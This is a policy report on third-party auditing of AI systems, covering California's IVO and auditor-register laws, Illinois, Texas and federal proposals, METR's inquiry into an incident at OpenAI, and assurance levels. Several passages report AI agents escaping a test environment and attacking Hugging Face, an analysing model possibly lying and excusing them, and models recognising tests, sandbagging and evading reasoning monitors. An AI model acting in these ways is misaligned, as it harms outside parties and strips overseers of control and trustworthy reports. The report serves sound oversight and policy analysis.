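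The other late change was to what auditors examine. The earlier draft defined a covered AI audit as one that assessed whether a system met state law's minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The final definition refers instead to the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply. This moves the covered audit from something like a product test toward the management-system audits used for ISO/IEC 42001 certification. An auditor could find that a company has a good procedure for handling dangerous answers without testing its chatbot.

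IVOs should do more than that, because the agency must consider whether they can assess the risks of an AI system in operation. But each IVO proposes its own benchmarks and metrics when it applies. The July version would have had a commission write two levels of standards, one for minimum compliance and a higher one for advanced safety. The final law drops both. Instead, the agency is to consult working groups about existing standards. These groups must include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts.

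Without a common standard, two IVOs could examine the same chatbot and reach different conclusions, and a buyer would have to read both methods to understand why. One argument for allowing this at first is that nobody yet knows which tests best predict harm from AI, and a single standard might fix the wrong ones in place. The California Chamber of Commerce had also objected, with good reason, that the July version's seven commissioners could hardly know enough to set standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other use of AI. But if every assessor keeps its own method indefinitely, developers will be able to choose the one their product is most likely to pass.

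The July version would also have put the program in the Business and Consumer Services Agency, but the final law gives it to a different agency. Rohit Chopra, a former FTC commissioner who criticised paid COPPA certifiers, has headed the Business and Consumer Services Agency since it opened in July. He might have regulated the IVOs' fees and consulting more strictly than the law requires, but that is only a guess from his record.

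### What the public will learn from IVOs

Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the Legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. It must summarise its standards and methods and describe any changes to its governance and funding that affect its independence. It doesn't have to say how many systems it assessed, how many faults it found or how many developers fixed them. It may also redact trade secrets and information that could threaten security, as long as it explains what kind it removed.

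The March 2025 version would also have required certifiers to report aggregated information about risks and how well developers were controlling them. The reports required by the final version resemble the new technical reports on the COPPA programs, from which the government can learn how a certifier works but not whether it finds any problems.

The Government Operations Agency could fill part of this gap through the criteria it writes by 2028. It could require IVOs to keep a count, in a standard format, of faults found and fixed, which would help show whether assessment changes AI products. Before approving an applicant, the agency could also ask it to repeat another IVO's assessment. The law neither requires nor forbids either condition, and developers would probably object to anything that exposed their products' faults to competitors.

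### A register of AI auditors

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. By January 1, 2029, the Government Operations Agency must set up a public register of AI auditors, and from then on only registered auditors may sell or carry out covered AI audits. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires auditors to list their qualifications, the laws they audit under and the standards they use, and to explain the basis for any claims about how accurate their methods are.

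Registration is much weaker than accreditation. An applicant must submit this information, but the law doesn't require the agency to test whether the applicant can do the work. An auditor with no relevant experience could presumably register if it described its background accurately. The agency must tell the public that registration is not an endorsement, but clients may overlook that warning when they see a state registration number on every advertisement.

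The definition of a covered audit also limits who has to register. A laboratory that tests a chatbot's answers for a developer, without auditing the developer's controls for compliance with state law, apparently would not have to register. The same goes for a certifier that sells ordinary ISO/IEC 42001 audits.

AB 1405's independence rules are stricter than those for COPPA certifiers in some ways:

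- An auditor may not have a financial or business interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although ordinary audit fees don't count as such an interest.
- It may not evaluate a system, process or control that it materially designed, implemented or operated for the client.
- People working on an audit may not seek or accept a job with the client while the audit is under way.
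- Someone who worked for the client in the past 12 months and had an important role in the matter under audit may not take part.

The ban on auditing one's own work addresses a conflict of interest that the FTC did not. A registered AI auditor that also sold tools or advice, as PRIVO does, would have to turn down either the consulting job or the audit. The law still requires an auditor's report to describe suitable fixes for faults.

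An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after completing an audit. The final law lets them accept an offer the day after the audit ends. An auditor who hopes to move to an AI developer, where pay may be much higher, therefore has a reason to write a favorable report even if nobody discusses a job until later. The 12-month ban would have reduced that incentive, though it would also have made skilled auditors harder to recruit.

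Licensed accountants get a partial exemption. They must register, but the law treats them as meeting its rules on independence and reporting if they follow their profession's own standards, including those of the AICPA, the accountants' professional body. If the agency concludes that an accounting firm has broken the law, California's accountancy board investigates. The exemption avoids duplicate rules for a profession that already has detailed ones. However, the same standards govern SOC 2 reports, and the AICPA itself has worried about rushed SOC 2 audits.

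### How anyone would catch a bad audit

Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the client, which doesn't have to publish it. The report must describe the audit's scope, its results, each deficiency and anything the auditor couldn't examine. This helps readers see what the auditor left out, but the main reader is the company that paid for the audit, which already knows more about its system than anyone else. Auditors must keep their reports and evidence for at least 10 years, so an investigator could examine them if a problem emerged later.

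The law relies on complaints to uncover misconduct by auditors. Anyone can report it through the agency's website, and an audit firm may not stop its employees from doing so or punish them for it. These protections matter because a firm's own staff are the most likely to know that it skipped a test. The agency may investigate, remove an auditor from the register, or refer the case to the Attorney General. Before removing an auditor, it must give written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

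Neither law requires anyone to repeat a random sample of the auditors' work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The agency could perhaps add such checks through regulations, since AB 1405 lets it adopt further professional standards, but it would have to pay for them. The agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If 100 registered auditors split that cost equally, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. That fee would be minor for a large accounting firm, but it could drive away small groups of specialists who may be better at testing AI.

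### What could still attract developers

The remaining legal benefit applies in lawsuits over harm from AI, where the court must treat an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 as relevant but not conclusive. This is close to what the Consumer Attorneys said courts could already do, so the provision probably changes little.

It could also help the victim. Suppose an auditor warns a developer that its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and recommends a fix, but the developer does nothing. If a patient then sues and obtains the report, it would be strong evidence of carelessness. A developer that expects to ignore such warnings may prefer not to have them in writing.

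Dropping the liability shield may improve the pool of applicants. A full shield most attracts developers that expect many lawsuits. An audit that either side of a lawsuit can use is more valuable to developers that expect a good report and intend to fix what the auditor finds. Adverse selection should therefore be less likely, but careless firms, which an outside assessor might have improved the most, are likely to stay away.

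The Senate Judiciary Committee suggested that trust might give companies enough reason to seek an assessment, since customers and government purchasers could prefer assessed products. Business customers already ask for SOC 2 reports, so this is plausible for AI sold to companies. State agencies could also make an IVO's assessment a condition of buying AI, although SB 813 doesn't require this. Consumers are less likely to create this demand. Few companies joined the COPPA programs, even though these offered some legal protection as well as a seal.

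OpenAI supports both California laws. Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* presents them as part of the company's support for state laws until Congress adopts mandatory national rules. OpenAI published the post on the day Newsom signed the laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), so it could not have influenced the legislature's votes. Supporting a voluntary system also commits a company to little, because the company never has to hire an IVO. The Business Software Alliance, another trade association, opposed the laws because it feared that California's rules would differ from national and international standards.

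The best argument for the laws may be that they prepare for mandatory audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in July 2026 that California had considered requiring independent audits in several AI bills but had not enacted any such requirement. An earlier draft of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI (the most advanced models), would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety plans. The final version only requires them to publish and follow those plans.

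The committee traced this pattern to a shortage of qualified auditors and of rules for them. It quoted a letter in which business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". A state can hardly require audits that nobody is qualified to do, but auditing firms have little reason to train staff until companies have to hire auditors. When the requirement comes first, there may be too few assessors, as happened with medical devices in the EU. California is instead setting up a register of auditors without first requiring audits, so those auditors may have little work.

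### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois went further in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires yearly independent audits of major frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The bill that Illinois's legislature passed, SB 315, covers developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It requires them to publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether they have complied.

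Compulsory audits remove adverse selection, because a large developer can't avoid the audit by not applying. The auditor must get access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The lead auditor must sign a report that explains the methods used and describes any serious departures from the law. The state's Attorney General and emergency management agency can see the report, and the developer gives the public a high-level summary.

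But the developer hires the auditor, and the committee's description doesn't mention the state approving auditors beforehand. A developer could pick the least demanding firm that meets general auditing standards. The audit is also only as strict as the law and the developer's own plan. If a company promises weak safeguards and keeps its promise, the auditor may have to report that it complied. TRUSTe's first seal, which required only a privacy policy, had a similar weakness. Illinois's requirement is stronger than TRUSTe's because the plan must cover specific subjects, including cybersecurity and the risks of models a company uses internally.

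OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. They may have expected to benefit, because large companies can afford an audit and may prefer one predictable requirement to many. The audits may still be worthwhile, but the companies' support isn't evidence that the checks are demanding.

### A defence for companies that look for faults

Texas gives companies some legal protection without requiring an outside assessor. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect in January 2026 and bans certain harmful uses of AI. A company has a defence against the state's attorney general if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially following a recognised AI risk framework, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

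This rewards a company for looking for faults, which California's original shield might have discouraged. It is also much narrower, because it applies to the attorney general's cases under that act and doesn't stop an injured person from suing. The main weakness is that the NIST framework describes how to manage risks but sets few measurable limits. A company can write policies that match the framework, and no outsider has to check whether the company follows them until the state brings a case.

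### Federal proposals for outside assessors

The federal proposal most similar to SB 813 is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. It also uses the term IVO, but it would require large frontier developers to hire one twice a year. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the IVOs and set rules on their qualifications and conflicts of interest. The center would also receive the audit results, publish combined findings and refer possible violations for enforcement.

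This would give the government much more information than California's law does. If one IVO never found a problem while others often did, the center could notice and investigate. It could then suspend that IVO's license, ending its compulsory audit business. Developers would still choose their own IVOs, though, so the center would have to be willing to use that power.

Anthropic published a framework for regulation in the same month. It proposed that an independent evaluator review a developer's report on the risks of its models and publish a judgment of whether the report was adequate. Evaluators would have access to the unredacted report and the company's most capable models. They would have to protect confidential information, but could otherwise publish criticism of the company, including its conduct during the review. Of the schemes compared here, the public would learn the most about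 an individual developer from this one.

The framework also suggested exploring licenses for evaluators, and having government or a common fund pay for their work. Without licensing, the government would need another way to keep careless evaluators out of future reviews. No federal proposal for regulating frontier AI had become law by early December 2026.

| Scheme | Who approves the assessor | Who pays | What is published | Legal benefit |
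|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, signed 2026 | State agency designates IVOs; other auditors register | The assessed company may pay | Criteria and auditors' details; companies need not publish results | Courts may weigh an audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | No prior approval described | The developer hires the auditor | High-level summary | None described; the audit is compulsory |
| Texas | No assessor needed | – | No outside report required | Defence against some state enforcement |
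| Great American AI Act (draft) | Federal center licenses IVOs | The developer hires the IVO | Combined findings | None described; audits would be compulsory |
| Anthropic's June framework | Licensing to be explored | Government or pooled funding suggested | The evaluator's review | None described; evaluation would be compulsory |

Anthropic's June suggestion about funding comes closest to what worked in Gujarat, where a central fund paid the auditors. Large frontier developers could pay into such a fund in proportion to their revenue, and a public body could use it to pay for every evaluation. But the fund would solve only part of the problem if each developer still picked its evaluator. Gujarat's random assignment would be harder to copy for frontier AI, because only a few organizations may be qualified and some will have worked for the developer before. Still, with even three or four qualified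 evaluators, the public body could choose one without such ties and ask another to repeat part of the assessment.

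## Outside testing of frontier AI models

The few organizations qualified to evaluate frontier models already do so, mostly at the developers' invitation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) estimates that specialized non-profits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people on this work. Most outside testers get the same access as an ordinary user, but a few can test a model before release or read internal documents. Testers mainly check what a model can do, such as help with a cyberattack, and increasingly whether it tends to deceive people. They report their findings but do not award a seal.

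### How METR investigated OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, a non-profit that studies the most advanced AI agents, called for independent investigations of such incidents. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI then asked METR to examine this one. OpenAI also hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

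METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the inquiry. On July 29, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI asked for one of them, whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their misbehaviour. The agreement excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. A certifier would need answers to the excluded questions before vouching for the company.

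Two METR employees and an investigator from Redwood Research, another research organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They received the agents' messages to one another and transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, and they spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the internal research model behind most of the activity. OpenAI said it had shut that model down and closed it to its own researchers too.

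OpenAI first selected about 285 transcripts and gave them to METR. To check how complete they were, METR drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace them to agents in the transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six, and a larger sample of its own suggested that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search that METR could check. METR drew a new sample of 100 messages and traced 99 to agents in the larger set.

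The original plan allowed only two days on site. If the inquiry had ended then, METR would have based its report on less than a third of the relevant activity. OpenAI could have refused to reopen the inquiry, so METR needed both a good statistical check and a cooperative developer.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, do most of the analysis. About 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of the same model. METR caught the model making errors and excusing the agents' conduct, and could not rule out that the model had lied. A competitor's model might have been more independent, but OpenAI would have had to let METR send confidential OpenAI records to that competitor.

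### Who could edit the report

OpenAI agreed at the start that METR could publish the general scope and terms of the inquiry. Beyond that, OpenAI could remove any non-public information, which included nearly all the evidence. METR's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts in the public version, so METR paraphrased others.

The main protection for readers is METR's statement at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes a cut. Readers can't see the missing material, but METR has seen it and would have had to lie to hide a serious cut.

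OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and METR corrected errors and changed the structure, emphasis and tone. METR does not mention OpenAI having a right to block publication, but the redactions took time. METR submitted a revised draft on August 19, OpenAI responded with more comments and cuts, and METR sent back a new version on August 21. OpenAI sent its last changes on August 24, and both organizations published on August 26. OpenAI drew on METR's work in its own report, which METR did not see in advance and had no mandate to check.

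METR acknowledges that it depends on good relationships with developers and that it worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. It says these concerns affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. The admission makes the report more credible, but it also shows that an assessor can feel pressure from a company that doesn't pay it.

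A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted outside investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates plane crashes, with a law requiring this if companies would not agree to it.

Developers have apparently accepted less control over a report before. METR's *Why donate?* describes its Frontier Risk Report, a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to a second-hand summary, URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), the companies saw a draft about a week before publication but had no right to approve it, though they had already approved the material in it that came from them.

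### The $400,000 in free credits

METR took no payment for the inquiry, but it used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) connected those credits to the state's plan to approve AI assessors. The final California law lets a company pay its assessor a market-rate fee, which is a greater conflict of interest than free credits.

METR could not pay salaries with OpenAI's credits, which probably cost the company less than their list price. But METR also relies on "significant free tokens" from AI companies for its other research. Donations fund METR, which has not accepted money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. If a developer withdrew its credits and cooperation after a critical report, METR could still pay its staff, but much of its work would be harder.

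Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a basic audit of a frontier system would cost $300,000 to $600,000 in total. METR used that much in model credits alone over six days. A small auditor could hardly afford an investigation like METR's unless the developer or a common fund supplied the credits.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government funds its own tester, the AI Security Institute. Brundage and colleagues put the institute's budget at £66 million a year and its technical staff at over 100, compared with 21 to 50 people at METR. The institute doesn't depend on developers' fees or donors for income, although a government can cut its budget or change its priorities.

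The institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release. According to Brundage and colleagues, these tests found safety problems that the developers then fixed. This is evidence that testing itself makes models safer, but it is weak without a count of the problems or a comparison with models that had no outside testing. Several of the paper's co-authors work for organizations that test or certify AI, including METR, so they have an interest in showing that testing works.

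The institute has no right to see a model, even though it is publicly funded. Developers take part voluntarily, so government testers, like private ones, have to stay on good terms with them. Some developers have given government institutes deeper access than most private testers get, including access to a model's written reasoning and to internal documents. The British institute publishes more about its methods and findings than most government testers do, but what it publishes is still limited. It also helps fund METR, so the two organizations' judgments are not entirely independent.

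### Products that change after the test

An AI developer can change how a product behaves without altering the underlying model. It can rewrite the standing instructions, loosen a filter, connect a new tool or send some users' questions to a different model. A test result may therefore be out of date within days.

Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that expire when their assumptions no longer hold. Each certificate would name the model version, the safeguards and how customers access the product. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a review. Automated checks would monitor the live service, and auditors would examine things that change more slowly, such as management, once or twice a year. An early project called stampr-AI already checks from outside whether the model behind an online service has changed.

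Deciding which changes require a retest is difficult. If a developer makes 50 changes a year and a retest costs $300,000, retesting after every change would cost $15 million a year, and many of the retests would be pointless. A developer that decides for itself which changes are important has a reason to call them minor. An automated check can detect that something changed but may not show whether the product became more dangerous, and auditors have not agreed on a threshold for retesting.

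A certificate for one product also doesn't cover a company's other models. The main model in the Hugging Face incident was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so even a perfect certificate for ChatGPT would not have covered it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company for this reason. Such an audit would cover internal models only if the auditors also tested them; otherwise it would be another management-system audit.

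### Models without a fixed use

A car's crash rating measures how well the car protects the people inside. But the same AI model may be used to write software and to answer medical questions, so a general safety certificate would have to cover many different uses, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

One remedy is to certify a finished system for a stated use, such as answering a bank's customers about their accounts. The tester can then collect typical questions, agree with the bank on what counts as a serious error, and run the system with its real tools and filters. AIUC-1, the standard for AI agents, works somewhat like this.

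But customers may use the system for purposes the certificate can't cover. A narrow scope can also leave out the problem that led people to ask for an audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

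Even when a particular use of a model is certified, the model itself still needs to be examined. An auditor certifying a bank's use of a model may not have the access or skill to find a fault that the developer introduced in training. And a model that refuses harmful requests in an ordinary chat may still cause harm when a customer connects it to other software. Both the model and the finished system therefore need testing, which raises the cost and makes it less clear who is to blame for a missed fault.

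### What tests leave out

A tester who finds no dangerous ability may not have tried hard enough, since better instructions or more computing time can reveal abilities that a quick test misses. Tests can also overstate ability, because a model trained on the test questions can score well without having the skill. Even an accurate score may not measure the ability that matters. For instance, a high score on written biology questions doesn't establish that a model could guide a beginner through laboratory work.

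Testers can reduce these errors by keeping some questions secret, deciding in advance what would count as a failure, and testing versions of the model without safeguards. Testers can't anticipate everything users will do, so most proposals add monitoring after release.

Monitoring is weakest for rare harms. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 10 are seriously harmful. A monitor that flags 90% of the harmful conversations and only 0.1% of the harmless ones would find nine harmful conversations and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Reviewers would have to read more than 1,100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. A stricter filter would raise fewer false alarms but miss more harmful conversations. Criminals can also spread a harmful project over several accounts so that each conversation looks innocent.

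The developer usually holds the records, so outsiders learn only what it notices and chooses to share. The Decoder reports that in the Hugging Face case, at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible. OpenAI took that long even though it had the technical means to monitor its own agents.

### Models that recognise a test

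OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). A model that recognises a test might behave better during it than in ordinary use, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. It might also hide a dangerous ability by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

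A model that recognises a test may still behave as it normally would, just as a careful employee who knows the boss is watching may work as usual. But a certifier needs to know whether the model behaves differently when tested, and good results from a test the model recognised can't show that.

Unannounced tests are an obvious remedy, and they might have exposed the unapproved gel in PIP's breast implants. They work less well on AI, because a model can detect a test from an artificial prompt even when the company had no warning. Tests of AI therefore need to resemble ordinary work as well as be unannounced.

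Testers could send such prompts through ordinary customer accounts, which would hide their identity from both the company and the model. But they could not switch off the safeguards or inspect the model's internal workings from those accounts, and the company's terms of use might forbid the tests. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for researchers who run such tests in good faith. Some situations are also hard to fake convincingly. A tester can invent a customer's email quite easily, but would struggle to invent a whole company's computer network with years of believable files.

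A tester with deeper access could read the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but that works only while the model writes down what it notices. According to the same system card, GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Auditors could instead look inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test, but they would still need to show that they could find those signs reliably.

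Studying real incidents avoids part of this problem. OpenAI's agents knew they were taking a hacking test, but nobody had designed the test to see whether they would attack another company. However, this evidence arrives only after someone has been harmed.

### Four levels of assurance

Because no audit can rule out every problem, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how far readers can trust an auditor's conclusion.

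| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system and some internal information | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some internal workings of key systems, samples of training records, staff from several departments | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
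| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, relevant decisions and staff | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

The level measures only how thoroughly the auditor examined the company, so an AAL-3 audit could find that the company's safeguards are terrible. If companies began to advertise their levels, many buyers would probably think a higher level meant a safer company.

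Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. METR read an unredacted version of a related safety document, so it could say publicly whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable. The Hugging Face inquiry doesn't clearly match any level. Investigators had more raw records and interviews than AAL-1 requires, but the inquiry covered a single incident and lasted only a few weeks.

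In January 2026 the paper projected that AAL-2 would become feasible by mid-2026, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become feasible during 2027 if developers and funders invested soon. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because even $5 million a year is only 1% of $500 million, the revenue at which Illinois begins to require audits. Skilled auditors are harder to find than funding, and developers have good reason to worry about who gets access to their models.

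In March 2026, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public AI models and used $600,000 worth of credits, according to *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026). METR was not paying for the credits, and weeks passed before anyone noticed. A similar lapse by an AAL-3 auditor, who could see a developer's unreleased models, might be far more serious.

Secure computing environments could let an auditor test a model without copying it, and keep the developer from seeing the test questions. The non-profit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Developers could also make auditors work on their premises, as OpenAI did with METR, although this gives the developer more control over when and how the auditors work.

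### Who should choose and pay the auditors

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) makes the proposal closest to the Gujarat experiment. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, fund the system with industry fees and assign an auditor to each job. Developers could then no longer pick the most lenient firm, and an auditor would not have to please a client to get its next contract.

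The fees would be voluntary, however, so developers would keep some influence. If a company that supplied 40% of the money could leave after a harsh audit, the clearinghouse would have a reason to be lenient with it. Careless developers might also never join. A compulsory fee would fix both problems, but Congress would have to impose it, and companies may object.

The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, so private auditors should do the technical work under government supervision. This is a sensible way to keep politicians out of individual tests. But a president who could pressure an agency might also pressure a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit the auditors and assign their work.

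Brundage and colleagues also prefer private auditors with public supervision. They doubt that governments can hire enough experts or keep up with the technology, and they don't want one institution to control all oversight of AI. They would model the supervisor on the board that Congress created after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of American public companies. The supervisor could inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

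The AAL proposal is less definite about who should pay auditors. It calls for someone other than the developer to pay at AAL-3, but lets developers pay at lower levels for now. It discusses insurers, regulators, industry levies and business customers as alternative sources of payment, but recommends none of them because the evidence is limited. The clearinghouse proposal, by contrast, would assign auditors neutrally from the beginning. The false audits in Gujarat suggest that it would be better to do this before auditors have built their businesses around a few large clients.

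Limits on how much of an auditor's income can come from one client are hard to apply in such a small market. In other fields, auditors often consider their independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of their fees. An auditor that served only five frontier developers would get at least 20% of its income from at least one of them. It could take on other work to lower that share, or regulators could set a higher limit, which Brundage and colleagues suggest might be necessary.

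*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, recommends ways to make California's frontier AI law, SB 53, work. Under the law, developers design their own safety practices and publish evidence about them, and government bodies check what they say. The report advises on which companies the law should cover, how detailed their safety plans must be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also says California needs stronger outside assessment. The SB 53 approach can begin without a new federal body, but a government that relies on developers' own accounts may not know what to look for.

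Ziosi and colleagues value flexibility because nobody yet knows which rules will work. The Center for Democracy and Technology worries more that assessors will examine the wrong things. It warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Even a neutral, well-funded auditor could make all of these mistakes if the standard covered the wrong risks. The choice of risks is already contested. For example, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine emotional dependence on chatbots and the encouragement of self-harm, but they read SB 53 as not covering such risks.

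Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers, in either direction, but this safeguard would also be hard to apply. One member of the Carnegie report's writing group has since moved to Anthropic, and one of its advisers, Dean Ball, who also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, has moved to OpenAI. These moves show how few experts there are and how easily they move to the companies that an auditor would have to judge, though they don't show that anyone softened the advice. A long waiting period would make auditors more independent but even harder to recruit.

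So far, developers have tried the forms of outside assessment that leave them in control. They have let government institutes test models before release, opened some internal records to METR, and invited outside reviews of their risk reports. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organizations that includes METR, has written a first common standard, which requires assessors to disclose conflicts of interest and bars payment that depends on the result. But no frontier developer appears to have accepted an auditor chosen by a neutral body and paid from a common fund, so the best evidence for that arrangement still comes from audits of factories' air and water pollution.
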